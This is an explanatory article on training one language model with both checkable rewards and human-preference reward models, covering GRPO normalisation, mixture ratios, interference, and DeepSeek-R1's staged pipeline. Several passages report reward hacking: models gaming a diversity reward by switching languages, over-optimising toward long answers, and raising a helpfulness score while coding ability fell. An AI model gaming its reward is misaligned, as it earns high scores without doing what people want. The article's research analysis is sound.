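# Training one language model on checkable tasks and human preferences together: interference, mixture ratios and evaluation

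## Two kinds of training signal and how one run mixes them

Developers build a large language model in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, across a vast body of text taken mostly from the web. A model with only this training makes a poor assistant. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a pretrained model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might carry on with "What is the capital of Germany?" and more questions like it. Post-training turns this text predictor into a system that answers questions, writes code and holds a conversation.

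Post-training usually begins with instruction fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes its own responses, some procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, trained on people's choices between responses, gives the score. Lambert credits RLVR with gains on tasks such as maths and code, and RLHF mainly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

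A general assistant needs both kinds of training signal, because the same user may ask it to debug a program and then to help with a difficult letter. Training one model on both raises the questions of whether practice at one kind of task helps or harms the other, and how much of each to use.

### From data to reward

In the chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert illustrates how a checker works with the problem of summing all prime numbers below 20. The data item consists of the prompt and the known answer, 77. The model writes out its working and puts its final answer in a marked box, then a short program extracts the boxed number and compares it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs unit tests, such as whether a Fibonacci function returns 55 for an input of 10. The model is usually rewarded only if every test passes, though some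 developers give partial credit. Word limits and required phrases are checkable in the same way.

The term RLVR dates from 2024, when Lambert and others used it to describe how they trained Tülu 3, an openly documented model. They had first considered the name reinforcement learning with "ground truth" rewards. That name fits arithmetic, but many programs can pass the same unit tests, so a task can be verifiable without having a single true answer.

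The second kind of data is a pair of responses that a person has ranked. Suppose a user writes that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply tells them to practise and stop overthinking. Another acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run. A person marks the warmer reply as better. The resulting data item contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but no numerical score.

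To get numbers out of such pairs, developers fit a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score. The fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning a comparison. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

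A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A score of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself; it tells a developer something only next to the score of another response to the same prompt. (Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model on the pairs directly, often with a method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.)

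An open-ended instruction, such as a request to explain opportunity cost, is only a prompt, with no answer or ranking attached. The model in training writes the responses, and either a reward model or an AI judge can score them. An AI judge is an existing language model with instructions on how to grade. The judge prompt for MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, instructs the judge to compare two responses on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, to avoid favouring the longer response or the one that comes first, and to answer A, B or tie.

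Papers differ in how they turn a judge's verdict into a reward. *OMNI-THINKER* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained one model on maths, code, factual questions and creative writing, and gave the writing task a three-valued reward for preferred, tie and dispreferred. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that graded the whole response from 0 to 10 and also answered yes, partly or no to each item on a checklist that another model had written for that prompt.

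Language models used as judges have tended to score below reward models on benchmarks of agreement with known preferences, according to Lambert, but their scores depend heavily on how a developer uses them. On RewardBench 2, one such benchmark, Weng and colleagues list a score of 84.1 for a trained 8-billion-parameter reward model. An open Qwen model used as a judge scored 80.0 when it gave only an overall grade, and 85.1 when the developer added the checklist and programs to check the countable constraints.

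### Checkers and reward models fail differently

A checker tests only part of what makes a response good. A response that reaches the correct answer, 77, through faulty reasoning earns the same reward as a sound one, and a program that counts words does not check whether the text is true. For what the checker does test, though, the reward stays reliable under heavy training. Lambert gives this as the reason most developers use no learned reward model for maths and code.

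Unlike a checker, a reward model can score any response to any prompt, but some of those scores are wrong. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring responses, so it also finds ones that score well by mistake. This leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving. Overly long responses are a familiar symptom in RLHF.

Weng and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model several times on the same mix of instruction-following, writing and decision-support prompts, changing only the reward. With an off-the-shelf reward model, the score on WritingBench, a writing benchmark, rose from 50.4 to 58.7, while the score on IFEval, which tests countable constraints, fell slightly from 57.1 to 56.1. A judge with checklists raised the IFEval score to 65.7, and adding checkers raised it to 69.2, with WritingBench at 59.3. On IFBench, another test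 of checkable constraints, the reward model raised the score from 13.4 to 17.9, while the judge, checklists and checkers together raised it to 21.3. The reward model came within a point of that combination on writing but was further behind on both tests of constraints.

A model can still game a reward that a program computes. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried rewarding maths solutions for containing word sequences that no other solution in the group contained. The count was exact, but the model gamed it by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. A correctness check is harder to game because it measures something close to the real goal.

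### The mixture ratio is part of the objective

Li and colleagues treat a task as a set of prompts together with its own reward function, which lets one formula cover maths and chat alike. With $K$ tasks, training seeks the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R_k(x,y)\big]$$

Here $D_k$ is the set of prompts for task $k$, $R_k$ is its checker, reward model or judge, and $p_k$ is the chosen probability of drawing the next prompt from that task. The objective is the average reward across tasks, weighted by these probabilities.

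Those probabilities are the mixture ratio. A batch with 96 maths prompts and 32 chat prompts sets them at 0.75 and 0.25, and the best model under those weights may not be the best under others. Developers sometimes set the ratio unintentionally. In their joint training, Li and colleagues drew each batch uniformly from a pool of 12,000 maths problems and 6,650 writing prompts. Maths came up nearly twice as often as writing because its dataset was larger.

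Since $p_k$ multiplies $R_k$ in the formula, doubling every chat reward has the same effect on the balance as doubling the weight on chat. A checker's scores run from 0 to 1, while a reward model's scores may span ten points or a tenth of a point. Unless the rewards are rescaled, these arbitrary units would change the effective mixture ratio even when the weights $p_k$ stay the same.

### GRPO step by step

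Most of the training runs in later sections use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that needs less compute. PPO trains an additional model, typically about as large as the one being improved, to predict the reward. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average score of several responses to the same prompt.

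1. Draw a batch of prompts according to the mixture ratio.
2. Sample a group of $G$ responses to each prompt from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
3. Score every response with the reward that belongs to its task.
4. Within each group, subtract the mean score and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage: $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G))/\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$.
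5. Assign that advantage to every token of the response, then raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lower it for negative ones. A clip removes the incentive to go further once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction in the intended direction.
6. Apply a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the model. The measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and *DeepSeekMath* gave it a weight of 0.04.

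The next round starts from the updated model. *DeepSeekMath* scored its maths answers with a learned reward model, although GRPO is now closely associated with checkers. The paper describes group comparison as well suited to reward models because they are also trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

### What normalisation does to unlike rewards

Step 4 is where the two kinds of signal meet. The table follows three groups of four responses through it.

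| Group | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | After subtracting the mean | After dividing as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, two right and two wrong | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Chat, near-ties | 7.02, 7.01, 7.00, 6.99 | 7.005 | 0.011 | +0.015, +0.005, −0.005, −0.015 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Chat, clear differences | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 6 | 2.24 | +3, +1, −1, −3 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

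The two chat groups end up with identical advantages. Yet by the Bradley-Terry formula, the best response in the near-tied group would beat the worst 50.7% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss, while in the other group it would win 99.8% of the time. The near-tied group also pushes on the model about as hard as the maths group, where the difference is between right and wrong. (The table uses the population standard deviation. Some implementations, such as the one in *Residual Advantage* (2026), use the sample version, which would shrink every advantage here by the same 13%.)

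*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives a good reason to divide, which is that it makes prompts with different reward ranges comparable. Without the division, the best response in the clear-cut chat group would get six times the advantage of a correct maths answer, and the best response in the near-tied group would get about a thirtieth of the maths answer's advantage. Normalisation removes arbitrary differences in units, but also real information about the size of a difference.

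Dividing by the spread of rewards in a group can also amplify noise. Li and colleagues, the Meta group that ran the diversity experiment, model each reward as true quality plus random error. When the responses in a group are about equally good, most of the spread is error, and dividing by it makes that error as large as a real difference in quality would be. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, under GRPO's normalisation, the minimum error of a prompt's estimated update is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

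The Meta group also tested leaving out the division. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts with a reward model, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, another such benchmark, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. With 0-or-1 rewards on maths, they found little effect. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found only small differences among normalisation variants on school maths, though its model had just 1 billion parameters and trained for 80 steps. Each of these runs used a single kind of data, so they support dropping the division when training on chat alone. They don't show what happens when reward-model scores and checker marks share a batch, where the units would matter again.

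Normalisation also shifts weight among maths problems. If one response in eight is correct, it receives an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 when half the group is correct. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a question-level difficulty bias, and its variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division, rather than the subtraction of the mean, as the step that changes the objective. So GRPO does not maximise exactly the weighted average reward written above. Researchers disagree about whether this bias is harmful. Lambert points out that a hard problem with a single correct attempt may be the one most worth learning from, and Dr. GRPO reduces its weight.

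When the responses sampled for a maths prompt are all right or all wrong, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Chat prompts rarely drop out like this, because reward-model scores almost never tie exactly. If a batch of 50 maths and 50 chat prompts loses 20 maths prompts this way, 30 maths and 50 chat prompts are left, and the planned half-and-half mixture becomes roughly 38 to 62. The imbalance gets worse as the model masters its maths problems, unless the developers keep replacing them with harder ones.

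*Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) describes one intermediate fix, EMA-GRPO, which divides by a running standard deviation for the whole task instead of the single group's. This still cancels the reward units, but keeps a near-tie small compared with a typical gap between chat rewards. Even with perfectly matched advantages, the tasks might not have equal influence, because their gradients (the parameter changes computed from each batch) can differ in size and conflict in direction.

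### Three layouts, and how to recognise interference

All tasks share one set of parameters, so an update that improves chat can also change how well the model does maths. The effect is called interference when training on one kind of task makes the model worse at another, and transfer when it makes the model better. Developers can arrange the training in three basic ways, and interference and transfer can arise differently in each.

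In mixed training, every batch or stage draws on several kinds of data. The mixture ratio therefore applies throughout, and training on each task's own prompts immediately works against updates that would damage that task. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ended its post-training with a mixed stage that combined checkable reasoning problems with general prompts scored by reward models.

Sequential training uses one kind of data at a time. Tülu 3 used about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, and finally reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 checkable prompts. Developers choose the order and length of the stages instead of a mixture ratio, and the risk is that a later stage weakens what the model learned in an earlier one.

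Developers can also train a separate expert model for each domain and combine the experts afterwards. One method merges the experts' parameters, as Cohere did for its Command A model. A newer method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and learns to match the token probabilities of the expert for that kind of prompt. According to Lambert, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was the first model with a technical report on the modern version of this method. Lambert counts nine experts used for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. The experts cannot interfere with one another while they train, but one model still has to hold all their skills.

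Actual recipes often combine these layouts. DeepSeek-R1's mixed stage came after long reasoning-only training, and GLM-5 had three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation.

Interference has to be measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a model scores 50 on a maths benchmark before training and 58 after a mixed run, while a model trained only on maths from the same starting point reaches 60. The mixed run gained eight points over the starting model but finished two points below the maths-only model. Chat training may have caused that gap by damaging the model's maths, or the mixed model may have seen half as many maths problems. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare runs that have the same amount of maths training and differ only in what else the model is trained on.

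## What happens when a model is trained on only one kind of data

A maths-only run shows how good a given model can get at maths, and its chat scores show how much carries over without any chat training. A chat-only run likewise shows how good the model can get at chat and how much carries over to maths. Such comparisons are easy to overstate because the compared models often started from different base models, or went through supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning.

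### Checkable tasks alone: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known model of this kind is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and skipped instruction fine-tuning. They trained it with GRPO on maths, coding and logic problems for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting the reasoning between the required tags.

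On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school maths contest, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model also learned to write longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried alternative approaches, without examples of this to imitate.

Guo and colleagues report that the same training produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and that the model was limited at writing and open-domain question answering. They trace the language mixing to the base model, whose pretraining text was mostly in those two languages. A solution in two languages earns full reward if the answer is right, so the reward did not discourage the mixing. When they later rewarded the model for keeping to one language, its performance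 fell slightly.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 46.6 on IFEval. DeepSeek-R1, whose later training stages added general data and preference rewards, scored 87.6 and 83.3. The two models were nearly equal on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, at 30.3 and 30.1, so R1-Zero's lower scores on the other tests don't seem to come from weaker factual recall. These figures don't show that maths training damaged the model's chat ability, because a pretrained model with no practice at conversation would do badly on AlpacaEval anyway.

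Poor readability may not be inevitable. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to a model with a trillion parameters, which reached 84.2% on AIME 2026 after its first stage of training. The model began dividing its reasoning into numbered steps unprompted, whereas their 104-billion-parameter model had needed a reward designed for this. An AI judge compared the larger model's reasoning with that of four other models on 90 AIME problems and usually found it clearer. Scale may not fully explain this, since the developers also included a stage in which the model learned from its own shortest correct solutions, with redundant passages removed. All seven benchmarks were maths, so the result has little bearing on writing or conversation.

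### Preferences alone: reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), which combines the reasoning before answering used in RLVR with the reward used in RLHF. The model writes a plan and then a reply, and a reward model scores the reply. The prompts were about 7,500 real user requests, mostly conversational.

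The 40 training runs used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each in a base version that had only been pretrained and an instruct version that its developer had already post-trained. The runs used GRPO, PPO or DPO, and every thinking model had a counterpart that replied without a plan. Most runs began with a warm start, meaning supervised fine-tuning on about 6,000 sample responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "zero" runs applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

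One of the main tests was WildBench, a set of 1,024 user requests. An AI judge compares each reply with one from GPT-4 and scores it from −100 (much worse) to 100 (much better), with 0 meaning equally good. The best model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 14.3 on WildBench after the warm start and 50.4 after RLMT. On AlpacaEval 2, it rose from 34.5 to 58.7. Its counterpart without planning reached 42.0 on WildBench and 45.6 on AlpacaEval 2. So most of the WildBench gain came from the preference reward, while planning accounted for about half of the AlpacaEval 2 gain.

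The reward model and the prompts also made a large difference. The Llama base model scored 40.9 on WildBench when trained with a strong reward model and −5.9 with a weaker one. In a separate comparison, training on the conversational prompts gave a score of 38.1, compared with 22.2 for a random sample of Tülu 3's instruction data. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this gap to the many maths and jailbreak prompts in that sample (jailbreak prompts try to get a model to break its rules).

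Each RLMT model was compared with its own warm-started version to see how preference training affected its performance on checkable tasks. One such task is MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems.

| Starting model | MATH-500, warm start | MATH-500, after RLMT | IFEval, warm start | IFEval, after RLMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8 | 19.4 | 56.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.0 | 64.4 | 56.4 | 46.8 |
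| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.6 | 45.2 | 72.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.6 | 65.0 | 66.4 | 60.1 |

Maths scores improved slightly in all four cases, with almost no maths practice. Planning wasn't the reason, since the counterparts without planning gained more and ended ahead of the planning models or within about one point of them. On a set of logic puzzles, the RLMT models stayed within 1.5 points of their starting scores.

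IFEval scores, however, fell by 6 to 20 points. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether a reply obeys an instruction such as "do not use commas". This is interference with a verifiable task, and the loss is much larger than the one-point drop Weng and colleagues saw with their reward model.

### Which differences come from supervised training

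Bhaskar and colleagues report that RLMT models beat maths-trained reasoning models by 10 to 25 points on chat and creative writing. This is weaker evidence about RLVR than it looks, because three of the four maths-trained models, including OpenThinker2-7B, were trained by supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions.

Only the fourth model learned from a checker. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained it by running GRPO on the Qwen-2.5-7B base model with about 8,000 maths problems. It scored 4.9 on WildBench, against 31.0 for the RLMT model from the same base. But that RLMT model had also learned from Gemini's sample responses, so the zero run, which scored 22.2, is a fairer comparison. This reduces the gap from 26 points to 17. On creative writing, the zero run led by less than a point, 54.0 to 53.2.

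*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly about mixed training, reports a sharper contrast. It lists a model called OpenThinker v3 at 65.2 on maths, averaged over three benchmarks, and −50.2 on WildBench. These scores alone don't establish that training on checkable tasks makes a model much worse at conversation.

But OpenThinker v3 had no reinforcement learning of its own. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) made it by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million examples of maths, code and science, with answers written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The starting model could already chat, and scored 22.2 on WildBench in Bhaskar and colleagues' tests. If the two sets of tests are comparable, fine-tuning lowered its score by about 70 points. That is severe interference, but it came from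 imitating another model's answers, not from a checker's reward. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the earlier OpenThinker2-7B scored 15.8 in Bhaskar and colleagues' tests.

A controlled experiment by Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* supports this reading. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths questions, one to imitate correct solutions from a larger model and the other using GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

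| Benchmark | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, average of four | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies improved greatly at maths, but only the supervised one lost its other abilities. Huan and colleagues found that supervised training moved the model's token probabilities much further from the base model's. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning reweights responses the model already produces, while supervised training pulls it towards another model's text. The experiment shows that RLVR can preserve general abilities, but not whether it improves advice or storytelling, because none of the tests used a judge to rate open-ended replies.

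Supervised training can also lower math scores. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 fell from 74.6 to 62.6 after Bhaskar and colleagues gave it a supervised warm start. Preference training then recovered 2.4 of the 12 lost points. Anyone comparing only the original and final models would blame preference training for a loss that occurred during the warm start.

### Which differences come from the base model

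Cai and colleagues also list a Llama-3.1-8B model with only preference training, which scored 4.9 on MATH-500. A Qwen-2.5-7B model with the same kind of training scored 71.8, so the Llama result alone is not enough to conclude that chat training destroys mathematical ability.

Most of that 67-point difference existed before reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues measured the base models at 13.6 for Llama and 64.6 for Qwen, a gap of 51 points. Even with maths-only reinforcement learning, Llama reached just 23.0, while Qwen reached 78.2. They note that Qwen's developers used a lot of synthetic data in pretraining, and that its base models already follow instructions and reflect on their own work.

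Preference training may still have done some harm, since 4.9 is below 13.6. Llama also scored lower on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, at 10.2 compared with 39.7 for the untrained model. However, the two groups used different prompts, and a base model's score can depend heavily on whether it puts its answer where the grader expects it. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, the warm-started Llama models didn't get worse at maths during preference training.

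### How far each kind of data carries over

Carry-over is easiest to see in Qwen-2.5-7B, because several groups have trained its base model on one kind of data with no supervised stage. In the table below, the runs labelled "two passes" are from Cai and colleagues, who went through each dataset twice. Three groups ran the tests, so small differences in score mean little.

| Training of Qwen-2.5-7B base | MATH-500 | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
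|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | −65.8 | 4.5 |
| Maths only, SimpleRL-Zoo model | 78.2 | 4.9 | 35.4 |
| Maths only, two passes | 77.2 | −27.1 | 4.4 |
| Chat only, RLMT zero run | – | 22.2 | 54.0 |
| Chat only, two passes | 71.8 | 44.7 | 57.2 |

Both maths-only models did better on WildBench than the untrained one. Zeng and colleagues observed that base models often fail to stop when they have finished answering. Learning to give a complete answer and stop would help with any request, which may partly explain the improvement. The size of the benefit is unpredictable, since the two maths-only models are 32 points apart on WildBench despite similar maths scores, and only one of them improved on AlpacaEval. Neither came close to the chat-only models from the same base. Guo and colleagues similarly found that reasoning-focused reinforcement learning had little influence on preference benchmarks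 when applied to a model that had already learned some conversation.

The chat-only model gained about seven points on MATH-500, a little over half the gain from maths training. On GSM8K it scored 82.7, below the 88.2 that Zeng and colleagues measured for the untrained model, so its maths was roughly unchanged overall. With twice as much chat training, its GSM8K score recovered to 86.8. Llama's results suggest that this stability depends on pretraining, because training on preference rewards did not teach maths to a model that was weak at it.

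The gains from reinforcement learning on one kind of data carry over only partly to the other. Reinforcement learning mostly leaves the other skill underdeveloped, but it can also do damage, most clearly in the drop in IFEval scores under a preference reward. The steepest losses, in OpenThinker v3 and in Huan and colleagues' experiment, followed supervised fine-tuning on a narrow range of tasks.

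## DeepSeek-R1: preference rewards in the last 400 steps

DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1 to keep the reasoning ability of DeepSeek-R1-Zero while making the output readable and adding the writing and conversation skills it lacked. The model learned from checkers through most of its reinforcement learning, and from reward models only in the last 400 steps. DeepSeek kept that phase short because it had seen programming performance fall during training while the helpfulness score kept rising.

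### Four stages, three checkpoints

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues describe a pipeline that alternates supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They tested the model after each stage and named the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

1. Cold start. DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved thousands of reasoning problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct, readable solutions. Its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote them in a more conversational style, following examples from human annotators, who then checked the results. Fine-tuning the pretrained model on this data produced Dev1.
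2. Reasoning-only reinforcement learning. Dev1 trained with GRPO on checkable problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The result was Dev2.
3. Second fine-tuning. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct solutions sampled from the stage-two model and added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. Fine-tuning on the combined set produced Dev3.
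4. Mixed reinforcement learning. Dev3 trained for 1,700 steps, the first 1,300 without general prompts or preference rewards and the last 400 with them. The result was DeepSeek-R1.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that the third stage started from the pretrained model rather than from Dev2, so Dev3 acquired Dev2's skills only through the solutions in its training data. The pipeline therefore has only two steps in which to look for interference in the strict sense, where the same parameters were trained further: Dev1 to Dev2, and Dev3 to the final model.

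Other developers took up the recipe. Lambert names Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B among those that followed it.

### What each reward model scored

DeepSeek had about 80,000 checkable prompts in maths, code, science and logic. It also had 66,000 general prompts for tasks such as creative writing, editing and role-play, and another 12,000 that tested whether the model avoided harmful replies. Checkable prompts kept the rule-based rewards used for R1-Zero. Each general prompt belonged to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and the reward model for that set scored the response.

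To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to compare two responses to the same non-reasoning question. It repeated each comparison four times with the responses in random order, averaged the verdicts, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also kept the lengths of winning and losing responses similar overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. The helpfulness preferences in this run therefore came from an AI judge, not from people.

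The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts, each with a response labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. Each label applies to a single response, so the model learned to classify responses individually instead of ranking pairs.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning and then gives the user a final summary. Guo and colleagues used the helpfulness reward model to score only the summary, to limit interference with the reasoning. A reward model that also scored the reasoning could score confident or pleasant-sounding reasoning higher than reasoning that leads to the right answer. The safety reward model scored the whole output, because harmful content can appear in the reasoning even when the summary is harmless.

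Hiding the reasoning from the helpfulness model only partly protects the reasoning from that model's influence. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a high-scoring summary also reinforces the reasoning before it.

### Why the preference phase was short

Most settings carried over from the first round of reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher values led to incoherent text in this stage. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Lowering it has a drawback for GRPO, because it tends to make the responses in a group more alike.

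Guo and colleagues warn that training for more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what people want. In a supplement, they plot a case where the reward from the helpfulness model rose during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

This is good evidence of interference, since the model got worse at a verifiable task while being trained to raise a preference score. It is weaker evidence of reward hacking. To establish reward hacking, we would want an independent judge to find that the chat replies had stopped improving, but the plot shows programming performance. The accompanying explanation also doesn't give the share of prompts that were programming problems. If general prompts had replaced most of them, reduced training on programming could explain some of the decline.

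Because the preference reward could be exploited, DeepSeek used it only in the last 400 training steps. For tasks without a reliable reward, it relied mainly on supervised examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. If the last stage kept the earlier batch size of 32 prompts, those 400 steps used 12,800 prompts, so the model trained on fewer than a fifth of the available general prompts. The training details don't include the mixture ratio for these steps.

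### Scores at each checkpoint

The table shows the model's scores at successive stages of the pipeline, with R1-Zero for comparison. CNMO is a Chinese school maths olympiad, GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions, and Aider-Polyglot tests practical programming. Codeforces scores are contest ratings, and the other scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
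|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
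| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Dev1 scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME and 25 points above it on both IFEval and AlpacaEval 2. Guo and colleagues call the AIME result a partial degradation and attribute it to the small cold-start dataset. But Dev1 was trained from a fresh copy of the pretrained model, so it had no earlier reasoning training to lose. Training on a few thousand examples taught it to follow instructions well and to reason moderately well.

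Between Dev1 and Dev2, the model was trained only on checkable problems. Its AIME score rose by 15 points and its Codeforces rating by 153. This training had little overall effect on chat, as IFEval barely moved, AlpacaEval 2 rose by about six points and Arena-Hard fell by about four.

Dev3 matched or beat Dev2 on every benchmark in the table. The largest gain, 19 points on Aider-Polyglot, came after DeepSeek had added software engineering examples. In the single-domain experiments, supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks caused the steepest losses, but here about a fifth of the examples were general, and chat scores rose. The new start reduced factual knowledge somewhat. SimpleQA fell from 28.2 to 24.9, and C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, fell from 91.9 to 86.4.

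In the final stage, AlpacaEval 2 rose by 25.5 points, Arena-Hard by 16.7 and IFEval by 5.2. Maths scores rose by one or two points and the Codeforces rating by 283. Scores fell on only three of the 20 benchmarks Guo and colleagues list. Two fell by 0.2 points, and the third, a Chinese test of short factual questions, fell from 66.9 to 63.7. SimpleQA and C-Eval scores regained nearly everything they had lost earlier, or more.

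The rise in IFEval contrasts with the drops that Bhaskar and colleagues found after training on a preference reward alone. DeepSeek attributes the rise to instruction-following data in its last two stages, and the short preference phase may also have helped.

The Arena-Hard gain probably overstates how much people would prefer the final model. DeepSeek-V3 picked the winning responses for the helpfulness model using Arena-Hard's judging instructions. Training therefore pushed DeepSeek-R1 towards the criteria that the benchmark later used to grade it, although the benchmark's judge was a different model, GPT-4 Turbo. Both judges assessed only the final summary.

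DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME and all the programming tests, but nine points lower on CNMO and four points lower on GPQA Diamond. Dev3 was even further behind R1-Zero on both before the final stage began, so preference training didn't cause those gaps.

### Paying for readability

The language-consistency reward is the proportion of words in the model's reasoning that are in the target language. DeepSeek added it directly to the other rewards on both reasoning and general prompts. If the target language is English and we ignore the reward for correct formatting, a correct solution entirely in English earns 1 + 1 = 2, a correct solution with a fifth of its words in Chinese earns 1.8, and a wrong solution entirely in English earns 1. Correctness therefore still counts for more than language consistency in any realistic case.

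The added term also lets the model learn from prompts that would otherwise give no training signal. When every answer in a group is correct, even small differences in language consistency determine the advantages.

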